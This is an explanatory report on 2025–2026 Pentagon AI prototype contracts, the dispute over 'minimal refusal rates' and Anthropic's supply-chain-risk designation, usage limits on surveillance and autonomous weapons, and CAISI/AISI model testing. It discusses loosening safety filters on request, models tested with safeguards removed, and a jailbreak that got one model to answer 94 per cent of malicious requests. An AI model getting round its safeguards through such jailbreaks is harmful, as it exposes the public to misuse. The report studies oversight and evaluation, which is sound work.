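Under the amendment of 27 February 2026, OpenAI will also place engineers with military units to help staff install and use its system. They may go to "warfighting support settings", including the combatant commands, which are the headquarters that run American military operations in a region or a field such as cyberspace. Engineers on site can see where the model fails and fix it within days, and officers can ask them for help.

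This arrangement complicates the trial, though, because a tool may work well with one of its makers on hand and badly without them. If the department wants to know how the system would perform in ordinary service, some units in the trial should work without the engineers. Sophia Goodfriend, who studies military AI at the University of Cambridge, objects to the close collaboration itself. She told The Intercept that engineers were working "in lockstep" with the department on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing, and that this casts doubt on the limits the companies say they have set.

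The agreement also covers what the papers call "OpenAI Mission Models", versions of the company's models designed for national security work. OpenAI was to test, evaluate and refine them on "national security problem sets", which the papers do not describe. The February amendment has a section headed "System Oversight", which might explain who oversees the models in use, but the government redacted its entire text.

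### How the other three compare

All four companies agreed to the information exchange, the tabletop exercises and the risk forecasting. Their contracts also share a passage about the "iterative refinement" of models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. The contracts differ mostly in what each company can offer.

| Developer | Recipient named in the notice | Work or material particular to it | Classified networks |
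|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI Public Sector LLC | Engineers placed with commands; "mission models" | Agreed in February 2026 |
| Google | Google Public Sector LLC | Briefings on adversaries' use of AI; seminars on responsible AI | Agreed in 2026 |
| Anthropic | Anthropic PBC | Prototypes tuned on the department's data | Refused the department's terms |
| xAI | AIQ Phase LLC, almost certainly | Live information from the social network X | Agreed in 2026 |

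Google will brief the military on the "AI tactics and techniques of adversaries", a reversal of the usual roles. Google runs services that hostile states use and attack, so it may well see things that the Pentagon doesn't. Kelly (2025), the Google executive who announced the award, presented it as continuing the company's long collaboration with the Pentagon. Ticong (2025), in *Four AI Powerhouses Land $200M Pentagon Contracts to ‘Support US Warfighters’*, reported that Google would also offer its own AI chips through the cloud, and systems that run without an internet connection.

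xAI promises its Defense Department users "real-time global insights" from X, which few competitors could match. Posts can give early warning of an explosion or a protest. They also include rumours and deliberate fakes, and an adversary who knows that the Pentagon's model reads X has a reason to post more of them. xAI also plans a family of models for classified work.

Anthropic's position is the hardest to judge from its agreement alone, because the military also used its technology outside that agreement. According to *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), the department used Anthropic's models widely because the company had combined them with software from Palantir, a data analysis firm already approved for classified operations. Separately, the Pentagon used Anthropic's technology to analyse imagery and other intelligence. Anthropic later refused to extend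 its prototype agreement to classified networks without bans on domestic spying and autonomous weapons, and the department turned to the company's rivals.

The released papers don't yet show whether OpenAI accepted closer supervision than Google or xAI. Only OpenAI's contain a section on oversight, but The Intercept had received OpenAI's agreement for classified networks and was still waiting for the equivalent papers from the other companies, which may contain a similar section.

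### What each side gives the other

The agreements allow the department to give the developers three sorts of information:

- benchmark datasets, which are sets of test problems based on military uses;
- briefings on operational missions and threats;
- the department's plans and strategies for adopting AI.

In return, the companies report on their models' performance and predict how the technology will develop. They also comment on the department's strategies, so that it can deliver AI "to meet the warfighter's needs".

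The briefings are the easiest to defend, because a developer that doesn't know what a logistics officer does will build a poor tool for one. But the exchange of plans gives the four companies an advantage over any competitor. They learn what the department intends to buy and advise it on what it should want. This raises the same conflict-of-interest questions as when a consultant helps write a buyer's strategy and then bids for the work.

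A developer also needs realistic examples to improve its model, but sharing the benchmark datasets goes against OMB's rule that civilian agencies must keep their test data from the vendor. The Pentagon could help developers without compromising its tests by giving them one set of problems and withholding another.

The passages quoted by The Intercept do not make clear whether a developer may train its models on military data. The mission briefings are meant to "inform development / release of technologies", which could mean that engineers use what they hear to design better products. The shared passage on refining models could also cover training on the department's own files. OMB's ban on using agency data to train commercial products does not apply to national security systems, so protection for data on classified networks would have to come from the agreements or from security rules.

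The plan seems to include some tuning on military data, at least for Anthropic. According to Ticong, Anthropic's prototypes would be tuned on the department's data. Tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, so that it learns, say, the format and vocabulary of an intelligence report. This training changes the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine how it responds.

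Khlaaf warned DefenseScoop that a language model tuned on secret material may memorise parts of it. Someone who can question the model may then be able to extract that material without access to the original files. Access controls on the database don't prevent this, because the model holds its own copy of what it memorised, in a form that nobody can easily search or delete.

The risk depends on who can use the tuned model. It is much smaller if the model stays on a classified network, where outsiders can't question it, but some risk remains because people with the same clearance aren't all entitled to read the same files. An agency can reduce the risk further by leaving the weights unchanged and letting the model look up documents as needed, with the usual checks on who may open each one. The worst case would be a developer that used what a model learned from military files in a model it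 sells to the public. Each agreement could forbid this in a single sentence, which could be published without revealing anything secret.

The department probably can't fully inspect the models itself. An organisation that holds a model's weights can run the model on its own machines, alter it and study its workings without asking the developer. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first head of the Pentagon's joint AI centre, told DefenseScoop that sharing the weights with the government would be "a big deal" for that reason. Anthropic replied that it does not share its weights. OpenAI, Google and xAI didn't answer DefenseScoop's questions about the awards.

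The companies have good reason to refuse to hand over the weights, which are their most valuable property and which a thief could use to run the model without any safeguards. A model can also run in a secure government cloud without the government being free to examine its internals. But without the weights, the department relies on the developer for repairs, new versions and explanations of odd behaviour. Critics complained at the time that the department had not shown it tested the models before the awards, and lacking the weights limits the tests its own staff can run.

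### From prototype to everyday use

Ordinary staff got access to the developers' models, including ChatGPT, through GenAI.mil. The platform could serve three million people, and more than 1.3 million had used it by May 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Pentagon inks AI procurement deals with seven companies, leaves out Anthropic* (2026).

The Pentagon expanded the platform before the prototypes were due to finish. The department's notices gave July 2026 as the expected completion date, and the spending records now run to the summer of 2027. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced deals to offer products from seven companies through the platform. Google, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, already had prototype agreements. Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia and Reflection AI, a start-up, had not been among the four winners of 2025. Anthropic, the fourth winner, was left out because of its dispute with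 the department.

The prototypes' results could still determine who gets a follow-on production award. HigherGov records all four agreements as competed, so on paper that route is open to every company. The Intercept reports no score that the prototypes must reach. The obvious test for software like this is end-user validation, in which the people who would use the tool confirm that it does what they need.

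User validation is a sensible minimum. An intelligence analyst will notice a useless summary sooner than a contracting officer will, and a tool that its users reject has failed, whatever its benchmark scores. But an analyst who reads a fluent summary may never learn that the model left out a crucial report. User approval, which is what Homeland Security reported for its interview trainer, would not reveal the omission. To justify a production award, the Pentagon would need to compare users' work with and without the tool and have someone check the results against the original material.

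The department has also expanded a prototype without reaching that point. OpenAI's move to classified networks was made by amending its prototype agreement, so nobody had to declare the prototype a success first. That may be good practice if the amendment only lets the trial continue in a more realistic setting. It becomes a problem if commands start to depend on the system before anyone has judged the prototype, because removing it would then disrupt their work. The published papers don't show which is happening.

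### The dispute over "minimal refusal rates"

Commercial chatbots refuse some requests. The ordinary version of ChatGPT declined when The Intercept asked it to help rank targets for drone strikes. One of the released documents defines OpenAI's mission models as models that "have minimal refusal rates", where a refusal rate is the share of requests that a model turns down.

The definition appears in P00003, an updated version of the contract. OpenAI and the government signed a separate document on 6 February 2026 recording the company's agreement to P00003. Three weeks later they signed the version for classified networks. It has the same heading on testing and refining mission models, but the government redacted all the text beneath it.

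The Intercept had asked the Pentagon for final contracts only, not drafts, and none of the papers it received was marked as a draft. Before publishing, its reporters asked the Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon whether the P00003 document was the signed version, and the lawyer said it was. The reporters then contacted OpenAI. Hours later, the lawyer told them to disregard the confirmation because the Pentagon needed more time to look into it.

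Nate Evans, an OpenAI spokesperson, said the company "has never agreed to contract language requiring 'minimal refusal rates'". He said the document was an earlier draft from the department, and that OpenAI rejected the wording and the department removed it before anyone signed.

Trevor Tiedeman, a Pentagon research official, also suggested the document might be a draft, but he said he wasn't sure what it was or why the department had released it. He promised a full explanation and then stopped replying. Days later the government's lawyer said the document "was not the final version" and that the correct one would follow, but gave no date. A department spokesperson added that the phrase does not appear in any "active" contract with OpenAI. In mid-September, TechRadar's *Pentagon wanted an OpenAI system with fewer refusals* repeated the denials and noted that OpenAI had not made the full contract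 public.

The department's statement would be true even if OpenAI had signed the wording on 6 February and the later version had replaced it, but OpenAI's statement rules that out. OpenAI's account is probably right, because a flat denial would be reckless when a lawsuit might still reveal the signed text. But the government's lawyer, who had access to the files, first said the opposite. Either side could settle the question by releasing the relevant page.

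OpenAI itself says, though, that the department did ask for models that seldom refuse. This could be a reasonable request to remove certain refusals for authorised staff. An officer who plans air strikes can't use a model that won't discuss them, and an analyst who studies chemical weapons will ask questions that a public chatbot should turn away. Khlaaf reads the phrase as "little or no safeguards", which would be much more alarming. The definition supports either reading, because it gives no number and doesn't say which requests count.

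A better clause would list the requests the model should answer for military users and those it should still refuse. The two sides could then agree on a set of examples from each list and measure refusals separately for each, rather than as a single overall rate. A low rate on the first list would show that the tool was useful, but on the second it would show that its safeguards had failed.

The department may also be able to get fewer refusals without putting the phrase "minimal refusal rates" in a contract. Built In's *Google Is Deepening Its AI Ties With the Pentagon* reports that Google's 2026 agreement for classified networks covers changes to its safety settings and filters at the government's request, and that the language resembles that of the department's deals with OpenAI and xAI. If OpenAI's signed contract has a similar clause, the company could still have to loosen its model's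 filters whenever the department asks, even if it had the phrase removed.

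## The dispute over which military uses a developer can refuse

The Pentagon's wish for models that rarely refuse requests was part of a larger dispute over usage terms. In 2026 the Department of Defense and Anthropic disagreed over whether a company can sell the military a model and still forbid some lawful uses. Anthropic wanted to forbid two such uses, and the department responded by barring it from defence work. OpenAI, Google and xAI, which had won the same prototype awards in 2025, accepted lawful use as the general rule and put their models on classified networks.

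### How the talks broke down

Well before the dispute began, American defence and intelligence agencies were using Claude, Anthropic's family of models. They had done so since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). From March 2025 the defence department used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other companies' platforms. It also gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting.

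Anthropic's terms for defence customers were looser than its public ones. They allowed offensive cyber operations, some intelligence collection and analysis of foreign intelligence. They always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon picks and attacks its targets without a human decision.

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on the department's GenAI.mil platform. The department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged drafts throughout the winter.

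Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products could let someone tamper with military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei's public reply, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), pointed out that one threat treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential.

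The department made a last offer shortly before the deadline. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the offer made "virtually no progress", because it included legal wording that would let the department disregard the safeguards "at will". The department's spokesman Sean Parnell, quoted by DW, wrote that it had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", or in weapons that operate without human involvement. These were the two uses Anthropic had ruled out.

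At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Defense Department and others. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from "any commercial activity" with the company, even on work unrelated to defence. Other agencies quickly followed, including Homeland Security, which had named Anthropic as a partner in its 2024 pilots and now ordered its staff to block the company's tools.

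OpenAI agreed terms for classified networks the same day. In May the department announced agreements for classified networks with seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and xAI's owner, SpaceX, according to Noury, a Military Times reporter. The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* also lists Oracle. The agreements cover networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7. The department did not answer a request for their financial terms.

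According to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), the department was ready by September to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October.

### Two statutes and two rulings

The department had designated Anthropic under two statutes, so on 9 March the company sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures that month and ruled against them on 27 August. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising the government, and had denied it a hearing beforehand.

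Lin found that the department's whole rationale was a four-page memo that Michael wrote one business day after Hegseth announced the decision. The department's own rules require the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk, but Michael assessed it himself while he was negotiating the contract. On 4 March, two days after the date on his memo, he emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close". Lin accepted that the department could choose another supplier, and left it free to end its contracts with Anthropic lawfully.

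The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, sided instead with the government. In April it refused to suspend the ban while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial control of military supplies during a war. On 25 September they upheld the designation by two votes to one.

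The wording of the statutes explains much of the difference. The law in the California case covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system, while the 2018 law in the Washington case covers the risk that "any person" will sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that training a model not to perform certain tasks is a way of manipulating it, whatever the company's motive.

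The courts also disagreed about why the department acted. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the Washington majority that the department excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI policy. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, he added that a "critical defense system" relying on Claude might "fail to engage" when needed.

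That is a sensible worry about a supplier, but the majority reads "manipulate" very broadly. Every frontier developer trains its models to decline some requests, and OpenAI promises to keep safety limits in the version it supplies to the military. On this reading, the department could designate any of them once it objected to a limit. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson similarly wrote in dissent that a contractor must now accept the secretary's demands or risk designation. She thought Congress was concerned with threats such as foreign sabotage, not an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product.

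On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing, including by the full court. It argued that the ruling turns a law against hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

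At the start of December 2026, the department can still exclude Claude from its own systems and from its contractors' defence work. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) points out that the September ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. The government has not stopped dealing with the company either. The California order cites news reports from April that the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Defense Department, had begun using Mythos, an Anthropic model that is good at finding security flaws.

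Michael defended the designation on CNBC on 20 November. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him complaining that Anthropic's terms prohibit "battlefield management applications" and weapons development. Neither is among the two restrictions Anthropic kept, according to the California court's account of the talks.

### The terms side by side

OpenAI announced that it had the same two red lines as Anthropic, plus a ban on high-stakes automated decisions. Tech Policy Press found this perplexing, because the department had just broken with Anthropic over what looked like the same demands. The contract language in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) is narrower than the red lines, which helps explain why the department treated the two companies differently.

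| Subject | Anthropic's conditions | OpenAI's published terms | May 2026 agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| General rule | Most military uses allowed | "All lawful purposes" | "Lawful operational use" |
| Surveillance of Americans | No mass domestic surveillance, even if lawful | February: no "unconstrained monitoring" of private information; March: no intentional domestic surveillance | Not published |
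| Personal data bought from companies | Covered if used for mass surveillance | March: no deliberate tracking of Americans with it | Not published |
| Autonomous weapons | No fully autonomous weapons | Model may not direct them independently where law or policy requires human control | Not published |
| Other important decisions | No condition | Model may not take those that need human approval under the same rules | Not published |

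The difference is clearest in the weapons clause. Anthropic's condition would apply whatever the law said, while OpenAI's applies only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

OpenAI says its contract refers to the laws and policies as they stood when it signed, so a later change would not loosen the limits. The published text supports this only in part. It cites the department's directive on autonomous weapons by date, 25 January 2023, and requires rigorous testing under it. But the wording on human control has no date, and a future official could read it to mean whatever policy is then in force.

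As a further safeguard, OpenAI runs the model only in the cloud, because it says a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device itself. Running it there makes it harder to use the model in a drone that has to work without a connection. But a model in a data centre can still choose targets and send them to a weapon over a network, so the contract's wording still matters.

After widespread criticism of the first surveillance clause, OpenAI and the department negotiated two additions, which the company published on 2 March. One bans intentional domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals", and the other specifies that the ban covers deliberate tracking with commercially acquired personal data. The next day, SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026) relayed a report that the two sides had not yet signed the revision.

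OpenAI also said the department had "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service, but this promise does not appear in the clauses OpenAI published. The company says serving those agencies would take a new agreement, whereas its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a post quoted by Townhall that it would take "a follow-on modification to our contract". A modification could be much easier to arrange, since OpenAI's move to classified networks was an amendment to its 2025 prototype agreement. The Intercept (2026) judged that OpenAI's shifting statements that week only raised more questions.

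Much less is known about the other companies' terms. OpenAI says it asked the department to offer OpenAI's own terms to every developer, and The Decoder presumes that the others accepted them, but neither the department nor the companies have confirmed this. An agreement for "lawful operational use" could contain all of OpenAI's limits or none. OpenAI published its clauses without revealing any military operations, so the department could do the same with the other companies' clauses.

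### Location data that anyone can buy

Amodei's main example of a gap in the law is that the government doesn't need a warrant to buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations from companies. US intelligence agencies have acknowledged that the practice raises privacy concerns, and members of both parties in Congress oppose it.

Suppose a defence agency buys a year of phone location records for an American city, with each phone identified by a number rather than a name. A model could find where each phone is at night, match that place to an address, and list everyone who attended a particular demonstration. Analysts could do this by hand for a few people, but a model makes it practical for the whole city.

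If the purchase is lawful and no other rule forbids the analysis, a contract for "all lawful uses" allows it. Anthropic's condition prohibits the analysis even if it is lawful, because it is mass surveillance of Americans.

OpenAI's February wording leaves the answer unclear. The agency could argue that openly sold records are not "private information", or that its internal procedures mean the monitoring is not "unconstrained". The March wording is much better here, because it names commercially acquired data and forbids using it for deliberate tracking.

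Even the March wording is unclear if the facts change slightly. Suppose instead that the agency buys worldwide records to follow foreign officers, and the data includes many Americans. The model may build profiles of those Americans while it looks for the officers, without being told to. OpenAI's terms forbid only "intentional" surveillance and "deliberate" tracking. Anthropic had warned during the talks that Claude could collect "more information about U.S. persons than the user intended".

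This also explains how the department could call mass surveillance illegal and still refuse to sign a ban on it. If "surveillance" means only what the law already prohibits, the department gives up nothing by promising to obey the law. Anthropic uses the word for anything that produces a detailed picture of people's lives on a large scale, including from data that anyone may buy. A contract could avoid the argument by naming the kinds of data and analysis it forbids.

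### What a developer can see on a classified network

A ban on a use is hard to enforce if the developer can't see how the customer uses the model. On the commercial version of Claude, Anthropic's safeguards can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic can't read the scores or block anything. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the company also can't see the department's prompts, or alter or shut down a model once it is in place. Anthropic therefore had no technical means of enforcing the two restrictions on defence users, which were promises in a contract.

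Anthropic's influence comes before delivery, when it can train a model to decline certain tasks, a tendency that remains afterwards. To change that tendency, Anthropic has to train and supply a replacement model, which the department and its cloud suppliers test before approving it for use.

The department originally warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. It later abandoned that claim, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), but the D.C. Circuit thought it enough that the company trained the model and could in theory supply altered updates.

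A developer may know little about how the military uses its model. Anthropic, for example, couldn't look up what the military had done with Claude. *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a report in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul, relays Al Jazeera's account that American forces used Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan leader. In California, Michael complained that an Anthropic executive, talking to another military supplier, had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. Amodei told the department that the company had no objection, but Michael's memo still listed the questioning as evidence of a "hostile posture".

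The war with Iran began on 28 February, the day after Trump's order, and the military kept using Claude during the phase-out. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026) reported that Claude was then running in Maven, the targeting system that grew out of the Pentagon's 2017 pilot. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One American strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

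According to press reports citing US officials, the strike resulted from outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir, which builds Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision on a strike, and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in this one.

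His answer fits what the California court found, since Anthropic has no way to check. The strike may not have broken Anthropic's terms, which allow the military to use Claude in targeting as long as people make the decisions. But if Claude misled someone, the company needs to know so that it can correct the fault in its next model, and under these arrangements it would find out only if the department told it.

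OpenAI says its own arrangement lets it see more of how the military uses its models. It runs the safety filters itself, including classifiers, which are programs that flag forbidden requests, and its security-cleared engineers work with the military. It says this lets it "independently verify" that the department respects its red lines. This is better than relying on a promise alone, but a filter would not work well on the location records described above, because a request to trace 400 phone numbers looks the same whether their owners are foreign officers or American protesters.

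It is also unclear who controls OpenAI's filters. OpenAI claims "full discretion" over them, but Built In's report on Google's agreement suggests that OpenAI's agreement may also provide for filter changes at the government's request. If OpenAI's account is right, the department has given one company continuing control over live safety filters after treating another as a threat partly because that company might interfere with a model. The difference in terms explains the department's choice better than the difference in technical risk.

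### A clause for civilian agencies

On 6 March 2026, a week after Trump's order, the General Services Administration (GSA) proposed a clause that would extend the lawful-use rule beyond the military, to AI sold through GSA contracts. Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026) explains that agencies would get an "irrevocable, royalty-free, non-exclusive license" to use the system "for any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract. Agencies could also connect the system to other government systems for any such purpose.

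The clause would also override the seller's own terms, according to Crowell's *AI for Government* (2026). A developer whose standard licence banned mass surveillance could not have relied on that ban against an agency buying under the clause. It would have had to accept the use or give up the sale, and many agencies buy software through GSA's catalogue.

GSA first planned to add the clause to its catalogue contracts in March or April but delayed this when companies asked for more time to respond, according to GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh*. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Response to GSA Draft AI Procurement Clause* (2026) conceded that "any lawful use" may sound reasonable but expressed "grave concerns" about the draft. Richards (2026) was more positive in *Response to Proposed GSAR Clause*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, and commended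 GSA for trying to set safeguards for government AI.

GSA's second draft, published in June, pulled back from the sweeping licence. It also replaced a proposed ban on foreign AI components with a preference for American models, and would require agencies to give sellers written notice and a chance to fix a fault before ending a contract for cause, according to Crowell's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The new title refers to the much narrower purpose of protecting data in language models. The clause was still only a proposal on 3 August, when the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of firms that sell to the government, filed its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026).

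The retreat leaves room for developers to negotiate limits with civilian agencies, but it does not affect the Pentagon, where Hegseth's January order still requires the "any lawful use" term.

### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon argues that voters elected the government, not Anthropic. Hegseth told the company that no supplier would ever have a veto over the department. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that it creates operational uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful uses of an essential system.

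For example, Michael told the California court in his statement that Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the limits. No commander could work that way in an emergency. Anthropic may have meant the exception as a concession, but requiring the department to call for one does give the company a say in operations.

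This is a strong reason for the department to choose another supplier, but it doesn't justify punishing the rejected one. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department move to a rival. Hegseth's wider ban would have stopped military contractors from using Claude even for unrelated commercial work, which would not have made operations more reliable.

Anthropic gave a different reason for each of its conditions. Its main argument on weapons was that today's models are too unreliable to select and attack targets on their own. Amodei accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be vital to national defence, and he offered to work with the department on making them reliable. This argument depends on test results, so the condition could lapse as models improve. The developer knows how its model fails, which makes its advice on this question valuable, but the department should also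 run its own tests.

The argument about surveillance is political. Anthropic believes the law has not caught up with what AI can do, as the location records show. It may well be right, but that doesn't mean a company should fill the gap. A developer can change its terms whenever it likes, its executives answer to shareholders, and citizens have no vote on what it permits. Its refusal also has limited effect when rivals are willing to sell, and in this case eight companies signed up within about two months.

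Critics of both sides object to settling the question by contract. In a statement quoted by TechRadar, Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, said the March wording dealt with the gaps in the original, but argued that people should not have to trust AI companies or spy agencies to keep them safe. The natural alternative is a statute. Congress could, for example, require an agency to get a warrant before it tracks Americans with location data it has bought. That rule would bind every agency, whichever developer's model it used, and members of Congress would have to defend it to voters.

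OpenAI accepts part of this argument. In principles published in July, it said companies should help inform such decisions, "not make them alone", and it supports legislation on the highest-risk military uses, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Limits on surveillance are best set by legislation, because they protect everyone and shouldn't depend on which company wins a contract. But Congress has been slow. When Amodei wrote in February 2026, agencies could still buy Americans' movement records without a warrant, despite opposition to the practice from both parties. A statute also needs some way to detect violations on classified networks, because the people under surveillance will seldom learn enough to sue.

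Until Congress acts, contract terms are one of the few limits that can go further than existing law, and even weak terms are useful if the public can read them. OpenAI tightened its surveillance clause within days of publishing it because outsiders read the wording and objected. Outsiders could not scrutinise the May agreements in the same way because the department has not published their clauses.

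## Testing of unreleased models by US and UK government institutes

Two civilian government institutes test AI models, if possible before their public release. The US institute is CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, and the British one is the AI Security Institute (AISI), set up in 2023. After about two years, AISI had studied more than 30 frontier systems. Both institutes rely on developers for access and neither can stop a release, so a test changes something only if the developer, a more powerful part of government or the public acts on the result.

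CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Biden administration founded it as the AI Safety Institute, which announced its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. MeriTalk reports that CAISI later renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. The agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. NIST's announcement did not list the terms that had changed.

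### How a test runs

The developer first gives the institute access to a model. CAISI's agreements cover models before and after their public release, and NIST says developers frequently supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Evaluators need these versions because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have answered the question. The agreements also provide for sharing information, but NIST's announcement doesn't specify which documents come with a model.

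A model tested with "removed safeguards" may still have some of them. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a report on a Chinese model, CAISI measured the abilities of three American models for comparison, with their system-level safeguards turned off. These are protections added around a model, such as filters that block dangerous requests. The refusals that the developers had trained into the models stayed in place, so the scores may understate what a thief could do after stealing a model and training those refusals away.

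CAISI reached the American models through cloud services, but it downloaded the Chinese ones and ran them on servers it controlled. It can therefore examine a publicly downloadable Chinese model more freely than an American model whose developer has signed an agreement with it. Using someone else's servers also means sending the test questions there, which makes them harder to keep secret. That would be unacceptable for questions based on secret material, and the 2026 agreements allow for testing in classified environments.

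The testers then look for particular dangers. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the institute's web page under its new name, gives cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. Some tests measure what the model can do, such as whether it can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Others measure how well the safeguards hold. For these, the testers switch the safeguards back on and try "jailbreaks", which are prompts worded to get round them.

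The results may reach other parts of government. Evaluators from other agencies can take part in the testing and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts that CAISI convenes. The developer can use the findings to fix the model before release.

If a test result is bad, the agreements rely on what NIST calls "voluntary product improvements". CAISI can warn the developer and other officials, but Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that nobody in the federal government or at the companies has a legal duty to listen. When the administration put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in 2026, CAISI had apparently tested the model days before it went offline, and its director had reportedly been briefed on what the model could do. According to Transformer, the evaluations had little influence on the outcome, which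 depended more on a struggle between senior officials and business leaders.

Results could also influence what the government buys. NIST reports that CAISI has a memorandum with the General Services Administration to help evaluate models during procurement. A developer could lose a sale because of a poor result, which would give it a stronger reason to fix the fault.

### Seven reports from more than 40 evaluations

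By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased. It has published at least seven reports, including those it wrote with AISI.

| Model | Developer | Tested or published | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded | Anthropic | November 2024 | Joint test with AISI before release |
| o1 | OpenAI | December 2024 | Joint test with AISI before release |
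| R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | DeepSeek | September 2025 | Behind American models in performance, cost and security |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI | November 2025 | Most capable Chinese model at its release |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | April 2026 | About eight months behind the best American models |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | July 2026 | Probably the most capable downloadable model at its release |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | July 2026 | Behind leading American models in cyber ability; joint test with AISI |

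Five of these seven reports date from before the count of 40, so about 35 evaluations were unpublished at that point, or somewhat fewer if CAISI counts each model in a report separately. Only the two reports from 2024 cover pre-release testing of an American developer's model. The other five are about Chinese models, most of which CAISI could download and test without an agreement. The public has therefore seen almost nothing of the work that the agreements with American developers make possible.

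This choice of subjects follows Trump's AI Action Plan, which directs CAISI to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, used the press release on the DeepSeek report to declare that "American AI dominates". It is hard for a government to be an impartial judge of its own developers' foreign rivals, and statements like this give readers more reason to doubt that it is one.

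The reports are better than the press release. For its DeepSeek evaluation, CAISI compared three Chinese models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. CAISI has also published results that favour a Chinese model. According to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*, DeepSeek V4 was cheaper for its ability than the most cost-competitive American model on five of seven benchmarks.

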